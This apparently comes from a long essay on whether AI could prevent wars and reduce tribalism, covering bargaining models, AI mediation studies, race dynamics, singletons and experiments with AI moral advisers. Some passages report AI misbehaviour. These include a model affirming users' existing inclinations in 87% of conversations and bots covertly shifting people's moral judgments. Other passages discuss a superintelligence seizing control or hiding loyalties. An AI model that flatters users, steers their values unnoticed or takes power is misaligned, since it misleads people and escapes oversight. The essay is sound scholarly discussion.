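Mistaken optimism can remove the range of possible deals. Say A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, while B believes A's chance is only 0.4. A expects 65 from war and demands at least that much. B expects 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45, so it offers A at most 55, and no deal is possible. If both countries trusted an AI that estimated A's chance at 0.6, the range from 45 to 75 would return. With these costs, a deal is possible whenever their estimates differ by less than 0.3.

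Fearon's best example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about even if it attacked at once. He had better information, because Japanese intelligence had closely studied Russian forces in the region. Most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not prove its strength without revealing the plans that strength depended on.

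An AI might have helped here in a way no human mediator could. Both governments could have shown it their secrets, and it could have published only the odds, then deleted everything else. But the governments would have had to trust it with their war plans and tell it the truth.

Governments often have good reasons to lie about how much they are willing to suffer. Suppose A and B agree that A's chance of winning a war is 0.6, but A does not know how much harm a war would do to B. A thinks there is a 70% chance that the harm would be 35, in which case B would give up as much as 95 to avoid war, and a 30% chance that it would be only 15, in which case B would give up no more than 75. If A asks for 75, it is certain to get it. If A asks for 95, it has a 70% chance of getting that and a 30% chance of a war worth 45 to A, for an average of 80. So A asks for 95 and accepts a 30% risk of war.

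A tougher B cannot solve this by announcing that it would fight, because a weaker B would say the same. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because they had expected Russia to bluster anyway. A government can make a threat believable by doing something costly, such as mobilizing its army, but that can bring on the war it hoped to avoid.

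A superintelligence could perhaps tell a bluff from a real threat by studying budgets, troop movements and leaders' past behaviour. It would still have to persuade each side that it was reporting honestly. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 2003 that a mediator who cares only about peace is hard to believe, because such a mediator would tell one side that the other was ready to fight whether or not this was true. Developers who wanted an AI to prevent wars might therefore do better to train it to be truthful than to want peace.

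In a 2015 mathematical model of mediation by Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani, a mediator that never lies prevents more wars by withholding some of what it knows than by disclosing everything. A good mediator sometimes keeps a country from learning for certain that its opponent is weak. If countries that claimed to be strong always learned when their opponent was weak, and could exploit it, weak countries would have more reason to pretend to be strong.

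Anyone's ability to predict wars is also limited. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, accepts that his conditions are necessary for war but argues that they are not sufficient. On this view, whether a particular war breaks out is partly random, and explaining it is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. An AI might then make wars rarer without being able to identify which ones it had prevented.

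### Promises that nobody can enforce

Some wars would happen even if both sides knew everything. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year for ten years. The winner of a war in the first year would receive all of that income, and A would have a 0.6 chance of winning. After that year, A's chance will rise to 0.95, perhaps because its economy is growing faster. As before, a war costs each side 15.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 15 = 385. If it keeps the peace, A might give it the whole 100 in the first year. But from the second year on, A could expect 0.95 × 900 − 15 = 840 from a war over the remaining income and would not settle for less, which leaves B at most 60. B would therefore get at most 160 from peace, so it attacks even though neither side has made a mistake.

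This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one cannot trust the other to keep it later. The two countries could agree that A takes 60 a year and B takes 40. Over ten years A would receive 600 and B 400, more than the 585 and 385 they can expect from war. In the second year, though, B could expect only 0.05 × 900 − 15 = 30 from fighting. A could then threaten war to raise its share of the remaining nine years from the promised 540 to as much as 870. B can foresee this, so the promise is worthless to B, and A loses a beneficial deal because it cannot bind itself to the terms.

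In Fearon's account, the declining country attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. He thinks German leaders were more willing to risk war in 1914 because they saw Russian power growing and had this fear, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself. The same fear may also help explain why Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands in 1939. The islands mattered little to the Finns, but they expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

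Civil wars provide further evidence, because a settlement usually requires at least one side to disarm while its enemy is still nearby. The political scientist Barbara Walter found in 1997 that negotiation had ended 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990, but only 20% of civil wars. Civil war negotiations succeeded much more often when an outside power guaranteed the safety of the side that disarmed.

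Being clever does not solve a commitment problem. Everybody in the example already knows the numbers, so an AI that repeated them would only confirm that B should attack. If B had not noticed that A was getting stronger, it would have accepted 40 a year, and an AI that corrected B's mistake would have caused a war. Better information therefore does not always make nations friendlier, because some false beliefs keep the peace.

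B needs a guarantee, such as a penalty larger than the 330 that A could gain by breaking the deal. For instance, A might deposit assets worth more than 330 with an AI, with instructions to pass them to B if A ever demanded more than 60. The AI would need enough power of its own, or the backing of somebody who had it, to stop A from seizing the assets.

A could also avoid the war by limiting its own strength. If its chance of winning rose only to 0.7, the most it could expect from a later war would be 615, which would leave up to 285 for B. With the first year's 100, B could have 385, so it would have no reason to attack. Fearon notes that European powers sometimes used a version of this method, when a country that gained territory allowed its rivals compensating gains.

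But B would need to check that A was keeping to the limit, and a capable AI could be very useful for this. The two governments might let the same system examine their arms factories and laboratories and report only whether each had kept within the limit, so that inspection would not expose every secret. Each government would first need to be sure that the inspector had no hidden loyalty to whoever built it, which would be hard because AI systems are themselves difficult to inspect.

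### The Habermas Machine

Disputes inside a well-governed country are easier to settle, because courts and police can enforce an agreement. The hard part is often finding words that everyone will accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built a system to find such words, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), and tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It used two specially trained versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022 that is far weaker than current ones.

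In a typical session, five people each spent five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One version of Chinchilla drafted many possible statements for the group. The other predicted how each person would rank the drafts, based on that person's written opinion. The system counted these predictions as votes, using a rule that kept near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, and showed the winners to the group. The participants ranked the winners themselves and wrote criticisms of the top one. The system used the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group voted again. A round took about 15 minutes, and the participants never spoke to one another.

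To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage over beginners, and it is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with an experienced diplomat. The machine's statements were longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of what people had said.

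The discussions also brought opinions closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the share of a group on one side of an issue from the share on the other, so a group split four to one would score 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the score by 40, so this is roughly one extra person joining the larger side in every five discussions. Scores did not change in groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. But groups did converge when human mediators wrote the better statement, so the benefit may come more from the procedure than from the machine.

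The statements did not neglect minority opinions, even though a system that rewards agreement might be expected to favor the majority. On average, people in the minority made up 29% of a divided group. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, which rose to 36% after the round of criticism. Opinions did move toward the majority somewhat more often than away from it.

The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42% to 57%, although the evidence for that change was weaker. Participants apparently became more open to outsiders and more favourable to their own nation over the same few weeks, which would be surprising if nationalism and hostility to outsiders were the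 same thing. Opinions on Brexit, the most divisive question the assembly discussed, did not change.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay, describes several shortcomings of the machine. It did not check whether the opinions it combined were based on facts. Participants never met, so they had little chance to build trust or empathy, which may matter when they have to carry out what they agreed. In a group of a thousand, the machine might produce bland statements that nobody could check against the original opinions. The essay suggests dividing such a crowd into tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the results in stages that people can inspect. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic debate.

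None of the machine's participants were enemies, and none had to give anything up. A harder test took place between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Andrew Konya and colleagues reported in 2025 on a series of online dialogues among about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, in which language models helped draft joint statements. At least 84% of participants on each side supported the final set of statements, which included demands to world leaders. Reaching that agreement during the war is impressive, but peacebuilders want to find common ground, and there was no comparison group without the AI. The participants also had no power to commit the people who were fighting.

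So better drafting can help when a deal is possible but the parties have trouble finding it. In the ten-year income example, A and B have no such trouble, since they could write down the 60/40 split in a minute.

### Whether abundance would end conflict

Asimov's Machines prevented wars mainly by making economic rivalry pointless, and some people expect a superintelligence to create so much wealth that nobody would have anything left to fight over. But Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that while AI would probably do a lot to relieve poverty, he saw no strong reason to think it would favour peace in the same way.

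The bargaining model gives some support to the hopeful view. Fearon points out that what matters is the cost of war relative to the value of the prize. If two countries became so rich that a war would cost each of them 40 instead of 15, while the territory was still worth 100, both would prefer any split that gave A between 20 and 100 to fighting. A deal would remain possible even if their estimates of A's chance of winning differed by as much as 0.8. Wealth from the disputed land itself would not help. If a discovery there doubled its value to 200 and war still cost 15, the range would run from 105 to 135, as wide as before but half as large relative to the prize.

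Abundance helps much less with broken promises. In the ten-year example, raising each side's losses from war from 15 to 40 lowers what B can expect from attacking to 360 and raises the most it can expect from peace to 185, so B still attacks. Each side's losses would have to reach about 128 to make a peaceful deal possible. Nuclear weapons raise the losses that much, but a comfortable standard of living may not.

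In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest could no longer make an industrial nation richer, because its trade and credit depended on the prosperity of its rivals. Four years later, Britain and Germany went to war, although they were among the richest countries in the world and traded heavily with each other. Angell could fairly say that events proved him right, since he had called such a war futile, not impossible, but being right about the economics did not prevent the war.

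People also fight over things that nobody can produce more of, and rank is the clearest example. Only one country can be the most powerful in the world, however rich the others become. In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half preferred the smaller income. The choice was hypothetical and concerned individuals, but some of Tajfel's participants similarly gave up points for their own group to widen its lead.

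Status is a little less limited than it seems, because there are many ways to rank nations. One nation may take pride in its football, another in its universities and a third in its food, and each can believe that it excels at what matters most. A society with more time and money could support more of these competitions, but they might not satisfy a government that wanted other governments to obey it.

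Sacred values are a harder problem. In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported experiments with Jewish settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Participants read about possible peace deals in which their side would give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Some participants rejected any such trade on principle. When the researchers added money or other material benefits to the deal, these people became angrier and more supportive of violence. Their anger and support for violence decreased when the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

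An AI that treated every dispute as a question of price could therefore make some of them worse by offering more. The same results suggest that an apology, or giving up a claim, may move people whom money would insult, even when it requires little material sacrifice. As a patient mediator with a deep knowledge of both cultures, an AI might find such gestures that negotiators had overlooked.

Sometimes the sacred thing is a place that neither side will share. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. The two sides could toss a coin for the place, which would give each the same chance as an evenly matched war without killing anyone, but the loser would still have an army, and the two sides lack a way to make it accept the result. Fearon also doubts that many things are indivisible by nature. He points out that princes used to buy, sell and partition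 land fairly freely, and the rise of nationalism made this harder for later leaders. On that account, national loyalty can cause wars by ruling out compromises, even when people bear the other nation no ill will.

### How the race could make rivalry worse

The first country to build a superintelligence may quickly become much stronger than its rivals. That prospect would put it in the position of country A, whose chance of victory is about to jump from 0.6 to 0.95, and its rivals in the position of country B. Trying to build a machine that could settle disputes between nations might therefore give them a new reason to fight.

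In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that states would not wait for this to happen, but would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI, first with cyberattacks and possibly later by bombing data centres. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought the threat of sabotage could deter everyone from racing. This might work if governments can tell how close their rivals are to dominance. But AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, so a nervous government might guess wrong and attack too early.

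Wright reads the same paper mainly as a warning. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he argues that a headlong race invites this kind of attack, and that the resulting instability could produce the authoritarianism the race was supposed to prevent. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, raised the counterargument that making a superintelligence safe may require help from very capable AI, so a careful company with a lead could use it to spend perhaps three to six months on safety work before others caught up. Wright was unconvinced. One reason to share his doubts, based on the bargaining model, is that a lead large enough to allow this work may also be large enough to frighten a rival into attacking.

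AI could also make striking first more attractive. Suppose that advanced cyberweapons gave A a 0.8 chance of winning if it attacked by surprise, but only a 0.4 chance if B did. A could expect 65 from attacking first and B could expect 45. Those add up to more than 100, so no division of the territory could give both countries as much as they would expect from attacking first. The numbers are the same as in the case of mistaken optimism, but here both countries' expectations are correct. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He found little evidence that this temptation had caused wars by itself, and thought it more often narrowed the range of deals that could last.

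Wright does not think a race is inevitable. Cheetahs and gazelles have evolved to run faster and faster because they cannot negotiate, but human rivals can, as he discusses in the Sinica Podcast's *But China!* He thinks the reply in that title is the one most likely to lead Americans astray when anyone proposes slowing down. Washington and Beijing have at least started talking. Wright also recommends what he calls organic transparency, in which close scientific and economic ties let each country see roughly what the other is doing. This would be an easier substitute for formal inspections, but it might also help a rival catch up, which is one reason governments have been cutting such ties.

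The danger of the race depends partly on whether superintelligence would be so decisive. If several countries reached it within months of each other, or if armies needed years to make use of it, the jump in power would be smaller and the case for attacking weaker. But a government that wrongly believed the winner would take everything would have the same motive to attack as one that was right. That belief could turn out to be a dangerous collective illusion, and present-day AI systems might do some good by helping governments examine it.

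### Peace through a monopoly of power

If the problem is that no one can enforce agreements between states, the most complete remedy is to create an enforcer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligence could each be a singleton. A singleton could let nations run their own affairs and step in only when one of them prepared to attack another.

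In the ten-year example, a singleton would punish A for demanding more than 60, and B could safely keep the peace. Barons similarly gave up private wars when monarchies became strong enough to punish them. Most people would agree that this was an improvement, though many of the kings were tyrants.

A singleton also has a commitment problem. It may promise to respect its subjects' rights, but by definition nobody is strong enough to hold it to that promise. Its chance of winning a later war would be close to 1, compared with 0.95 for A. People would have to rely entirely on its goals staying good, whereas citizens of an ordinary democracy can vote out a government whose goals have changed. A superintelligence might have one advantage over a human ruler, which is that its designers could perhaps build the promise into its goals. No one yet knows how to do that reliably, and a mistake might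 be impossible to correct.

Getting there could also be violent. Wright thinks some form of global coordination is coming, whether people build it gradually and by agreement or stumble into it through a crisis or a seizure of power. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) objects to scenarios in which humanity willingly hands control to AIs it considers virtuous. Torres argues that the vast majority of people do not want a superintelligence to run the world, and that advocates have not thought carefully about how the transition would unfold. A government asked to give up its army to such a system would face the same choice as country B in the first year, with even less to hope for if the promises turned out to be false. Some governments would probably refuse, and it is hard to see how anyone could disarm them without the sort of war the singleton was meant to end.

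Even a successful singleton might not reduce tribalism. Yugoslavia's communist government kept the peace among the country's nationalities for decades, partly by imprisoning nationalists. After its control weakened, politicians mobilized Serbs, Croats and Bosniaks against one another, and the wars of the 1990s killed more than 100,000 people. Historians disagree about how much of the hostility had survived from earlier conflicts and how much those politicians created. Either way, four decades of enforced peace had not made the country's people unwilling to fight each other.

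## Changing values through moral reflection

Peace would be easier to keep if people cared more about outsiders. Some writers hope that an AI could make people care more by helping them reflect on their values, or by working out what they would value after long reflection. A voter who has her facts right but still values a foreigner a fifth as much as a compatriot might change her mind if she thought harder about her own principles.

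### Whether a superintelligence would be less tribal

A tribal AI would be a poor guide, but there is some reason to expect that a superintelligence would not be tribal. Human group loyalty probably evolved because it helped people's ancestors survive, and an AI has no such ancestors. However, an AI without group loyalties would not necessarily be kind. In a standard example, an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would treat Serbs and Croats alike, but it would sacrifice both to make more paperclips.

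Optimists think greater intelligence would bring benevolence with it. The usual argument has four premises: some things are worth caring about whatever anybody thinks; a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what they are; any mind that understood this would want to act on it; and acting on it would mean treating all people well. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* presents this as a dispute between followers of Kant and followers of Hume. On the Kantian side, gaining knowledge should change what a rational being wants, so the desires of all rational beings would eventually converge. On Hume's side, knowledge helps a mind get what it wants but cannot tell it what to want in the first place. (Kant himself relied less on knowledge than on a formal principle that he thought every rational agent must accept.)

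Some enthusiasts go further and expect "superwisdom". They argue that a mind able to improve its own design must be able to tell better from worse, so it would also recognize the value of human beings. But to improve itself, such a mind only has to know which changes would help it reach its goals, just as a chess program can rank moves without assessing whether chess matters.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the standard reply to the optimists, the orthogonality thesis. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The thesis doesn't require Hume to be right about motivation. Even if moral truths exist and anyone who fully understood them would obey them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed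 to understand them that way. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner.

The dispute is over whether intelligence leads to moral understanding. An optimist can define intelligence to include moral understanding, but engineers might still build a machine that is not intelligent in this sense and is powerful enough to take over the world.

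If Bostrom is right, a superintelligence could be a fanatical nationalist whose only final goal was the greatness of one country. It would have a reason to keep this goal, because a future self with different goals would do less for that country. Arguing that borders are arbitrary would therefore probably do little to change its mind. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that rewrites its own goals so that others can trust its promises.

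The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in 2015 that showing a kind of mind is possible does little to show that it is likely. He thinks that intelligence and goals influence each other in practice, because both develop as a mind learns from the world. So he thinks a brilliant mind with a stupid goal may be very improbable. Bostrom could accept much of this, since he claims only that such minds are possible. The remaining disagreement is an empirical one about which goals the methods of building AI tend to produce.

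Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares are pessimistic about this. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that human kindness arose through a series of accidents. Early humans had to predict what others would do, and could use their own brains as models. Imagining a neighbour's pain then made them feel some of it themselves. Later, feelings that had evolved for relatives, mates and allies broadened into a more general goodwill. Cultural accidents followed, including the Christian belief that God made all people, which helped to end slavery. An AI starts without a humanlike brain, so it cannot learn to predict people in the same way, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect the same kindness from it.

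Their story about evolution is a guess, as they say. They also leave out that present language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including most of what people have written about morality, which might help. This training might give the models humanlike values or only the ability to describe them, and outsiders can't easily tell which. The same writing also contains a great deal of nationalism.

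Even if all minds did converge on the same values, those values might not favour people. The Oxford University Press essay describes a scenario in which superintelligences discover a cosmic purpose that has no role for humans. A machine designed to be friendly might then reason its way out of being friendly. This also casts doubt on the last of the optimists' premises, so designers cannot simply build a clever machine and wait for it to become good.

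### Coherent extrapolated volition

Designers would then have to choose what a superintelligence should aim at. It could not give everyone what they want, because people want incompatible things. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, point out that a machine told to satisfy human desires might do best by rewiring everybody to want something that causes no conflict, such as lying on the ground. This would end tribalism, but people would not have changed their values through moral reflection.

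In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should instead predict what people would want under better conditions, and act on that. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this deeper wish Fred's volition, and he lists four conditions for working it out.

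"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" by Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence act on what people would want under certain conditions. One condition is that they "knew more". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, but he would choose box B if he knew the diamond was there. In the case of group loyalty, knowing more would remove false beliefs about outsiders. Another condition is that people "thought faster", which Yudkowsky extends to thinking better. A nationalist with more time to think might notice that he excuses in his own country what he condemns in others.

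The AI would also imagine that people "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the AI should not count it as part of his volition. It would likewise discount the prejudice of someone ashamed of it. But a man who wished he were a more devoted patriot would become one in the AI's prediction. Finally, people would have "grown up farther together", so the AI would model how they would influence one another as they talked and lived together, rather than how each would reflect alone.

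The remaining clauses of the definition tell the AI what to do with its predictions. Where it cannot foresee how people would choose, it should leave their options open. Where their idealized wishes conflict, it should look for coherence, which is not the same as a majority. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. People's idealized wishes would then decide which of their desires the AI should count, and could even replace the whole procedure with another. (Yudkowsky was already revising the rules about coherence when he published them, because he worried that they would make later improvements too difficult.)

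Suppose France and Germany both want Alsace, as they did for generations. Even after idealization, their wishes about the province might cancel out, while their shared wish to avoid another war survived. The AI would act on the shared wish and might never say who was right about Alsace.

Yudkowsky also wanted a plan that rival groups would have no reason to fight over. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and were humble enough to fear making a mistake. They asked themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew doing the same work. He would refuse if they told him to follow the Qur'an. The best advice they could hope he would take was to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, and he could give them the same advice. The argument depends on each side doubting its own wisdom, which people in a conflict rarely do.

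The result may still include partiality. None of the four conditions requires people to be impartial, and a mother who knew everything would presumably still love her own child most. Some of this partiality might cancel out between groups. Suppose a world has two countries of 50 million people each, and everyone, even after idealization, gives compatriots a weight of 1 and foreigners 0.2. If the AI added up this concern, each person would receive 50 million × 1 + 50 million × 0.2 = 60 million units of concern, whichever country they lived in. But if the populations were 90 million and 10 million, each person in the large country would receive 92 million units and each person in the small one only 28 million. Yudkowsky's rules do more than add up concern, and strong objections from the small country could block some harms, but partiality would still favour large groups.

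He admits that a worse version of this problem is possible, in which 80% of humanity turns out to be selfish even after idealization and might vote to leave out the other 20%. He refused to prevent this by writing a list of rights into the design, because that would impose his own morality on everyone. His main safeguard is a possible "Last Judge", a person who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome.

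The plan also might not make anyone less tribal. Yudkowsky thinks the AI would hurt people if it argued with them or showed them its reasoning, since they should work out their own philosophies. He would also let people's most distant idealized selves warn much more readily than command. So if those selves were perfectly impartial for reasons nobody alive could follow, the AI should be slow to impose impartiality. Such a superintelligence might keep the peace among people who still disliked each other as much as before.

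### Artificial moral advisers

An adviser that talked to people would have a better chance of changing their values. In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu described an artificial moral adviser that would leave the decision to its user. They modelled it on the ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts, reasons consistently and has no personal stake in the case. The user would supply the moral principles, and the adviser would gather the facts, work out what the principles imply and recommend a course of action.

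The voter might tell the superintelligence that compatriots come first but foreigners count for something, and answer its questions until this principle was precise enough to apply. It would check how many people the fund could save and, if the choice was between 3 compatriots and 10 foreigners, advise her to save the compatriots. It could also point out where she had said that a person's birthplace should not matter. But if all her principles favoured her own nation, it would help her become a better-informed and more consistent nationalist.

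Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected in 2020 that this design leaves the user too passive, because the machine does most of the thinking once she has stated her values. They proposed a Socratic assistant instead. The user would bring a judgment and her reasons for it. The assistant would supply facts, ask what she meant by unclear words, point out faulty logic, test her reasons against similar cases, and remind her of common biases. She would then reach her own conclusion. Their design avoids prescribing because it includes standards for good reasoning but no moral verdicts.

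The assistant's choice of questions could still influence her. Asking how the vote would look to a dying foreigner would push her one way, and asking what she owed the taxpayers who paid for the fund would push her the other. A fair assistant would ask both, but someone would have to decide how often to ask each and in what order.

### Experiments with AI moral advice

Chatbots can already change people's moral judgments when their designers instruct them to. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underqualified relative. On a nine-point scale, a bot that argued for leniency lowered the average rating from 7.5 to 7.1, and one that argued for strictness raised it from 3.2 to 4.4. Two weeks later the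 averages were 7.0 and 4.7. Ratings of acts that participants had not discussed in moral terms hardly changed.

The bot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale. This is a weakness of the design, because extreme answers tend to drift toward the middle anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also concluded that participants had not noticed the attempt to influence them, because participants found the persuasive and neutral bots equally convincing. That evidence is indirect, since a person can notice an argument without rating it highly.

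A larger project compared two moral theories. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built a utilitarian bot, which judged acts by their effect on overall well-being, and a deontological bot, which judged them by moral rules. 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one bot or the other. In half of the dilemmas a harmful act led to a better outcome overall, and in the other half it did not. The researchers used a standard method to separate two tendencies. If a person rejects a share *c* of the harmful acts that do no overall good and a share *i* of those that do, then

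utilitarian inclination = *c* − *i*, and deontological inclination = *i* / (1 − (*c* − *i*)).

Someone who rejects 9 out of 10 pointless harms and 5 out of 10 useful ones therefore scores 0.4 on the first measure and about 0.83 on the second.

Each bot strengthened the inclination it argued for. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.98 standard deviations in utilitarian inclination and 0.90 in deontological inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.73 and 0.53. These effects were far more durable than the warmth toward Republicans, which had almost disappeared after a week. But participants answered the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. They also probably heard few arguments about such dilemmas in the meantime.

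In a second experiment with 274 Americans, Lyu and colleagues asked about 11 proposed policies that the bots had never mentioned. Their statistical model linked the stronger deontological inclination to less willingness to vote for each policy, including abortion rights and the death penalty. All 11 would have changed the law, so the deontological bot may have made people warier of change in general. The utilitarian bot had no such indirect effect on any policy.

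We can learn little about group loyalty from these results. In theory, a utilitarian counts everyone's well-being equally, but the dilemmas measure willingness to harm one person for the sake of others, which a ruthless nationalist might also have. In 2015 Guy Kahane and colleagues found that people who approved of such sacrifices were not generally more concerned about distant strangers.

People can also change a moral judgment without reflecting on it. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgments of the runaway trolley after an AI argued the opposite. They may have thought again, or they may have just deferred to the AI. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) makes deference look more likely, because ChatGPT's advice on such cases influenced people even when it gave no argument.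 Socratic assistants might avoid this, but there is less evidence about them. Perhaps the closest test is *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), in which people discussed the ethics of design decisions in groups that included AI agents. Participants became better at noticing ethical issues and somewhat better at reasoning about consequences. However, the study compared them only with their own earlier scores, and people can notice an issue without taking a particular view of it.

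An ordinary chatbot that nobody has told to promote a view may have no effect on behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gave participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. On average, participants chose to give £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 without advice, but these differences could be due to chance.

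The AI's own behaviour may help to explain this. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation it recommended £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. It affirmed what the person was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged anyone. A model can evidently favour great generosity toward strangers when asked directly, yet adapt its advice to a selfish user. If it adapts to nationalism in the same way, testing it outside conversation will make it look like a better influence than it is.

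People's trust in AI moral advice depends a good deal on how researchers ask about it. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people distrust AI moral advisers, especially utilitarian ones. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But after real conversations, Maier and colleagues' participants rated the AI much more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92), who were untrained and wrote only about 65 words each, against 525 for the AI. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4 with a stronger rival, the ethics columnist of the New York Times. Readers found their advice about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's when they had to choose.

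People may be influenced by AI moral advice even when they distrust it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covered 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human advisers more but still moved their judgments toward the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological (based on duties and rules). An AI adviser that told people to give foreigners and compatriots equal weight might therefore meet more resistance than one that appealed to rules such as keeping promises and not harming the innocent.

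### Whether reflection makes people more impartial

According to Singer's idea of the expanding circle, people who reason about ethics will come to care about more beings, and some evidence supports this. In 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer published an experiment in which some philosophy students discussed the ethics of eating meat and others discussed charity. The share of campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and hardly changed in the second. The students who discussed meat had extended their concern to animals, at least a little. However, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust had found in 2014 that professors of ethics held stricter views about meat than other professors but did not clearly eat less of it.

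People can also use reflection to defend their own side. Leigh Thompson and George Loewenstein showed in 1992 that people in a dispute tend to favour whichever definition of fairness suits them. A clever and agreeable AI could give each side a better version of the definition it already prefers.

Even honest reasoning may not make people less partial to their compatriots. Suppose the voter believes that compatriots count five times as much as foreigners, and also that nobody deserves less because of where he or she was born. An adviser could show her that these beliefs conflict. She could resolve the conflict either by giving up her partiality or by deciding that birthplace matters after all. The need for consistency doesn't determine which belief she should drop, so she will probably keep the one she feels more strongly about. Two people who start with different values might both reflect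 perfectly and disagree more than they did before.

In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would converge on the right moral view and also want to act on it. They argue that present agreement may be misleading because people with very different values all have reasons to support health, peace and prosperity. Once technology lets people build almost any kind of society, those same people may want very different ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about compromise between groups that care about different things. If one group mainly wants wilderness and another mainly wants new cities, both might get most of what they want, provided that neither can gain by making threats. Such a compromise would be another form of bargaining and wouldn't require either group to change its values.

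### What metaethics implies

How much agreement to expect also depends on metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned toward realism and 26% toward anti-realism. If realism is right, people could discover moral truths through reflection, and a superintelligence might be better at discovering them. But people would still have to recognize the truth, want to follow it, and believe a machine whose reasoning they might not be able to check. Some partiality might also be justified, in which case the wisest adviser would tell the voter to keep part of hers.

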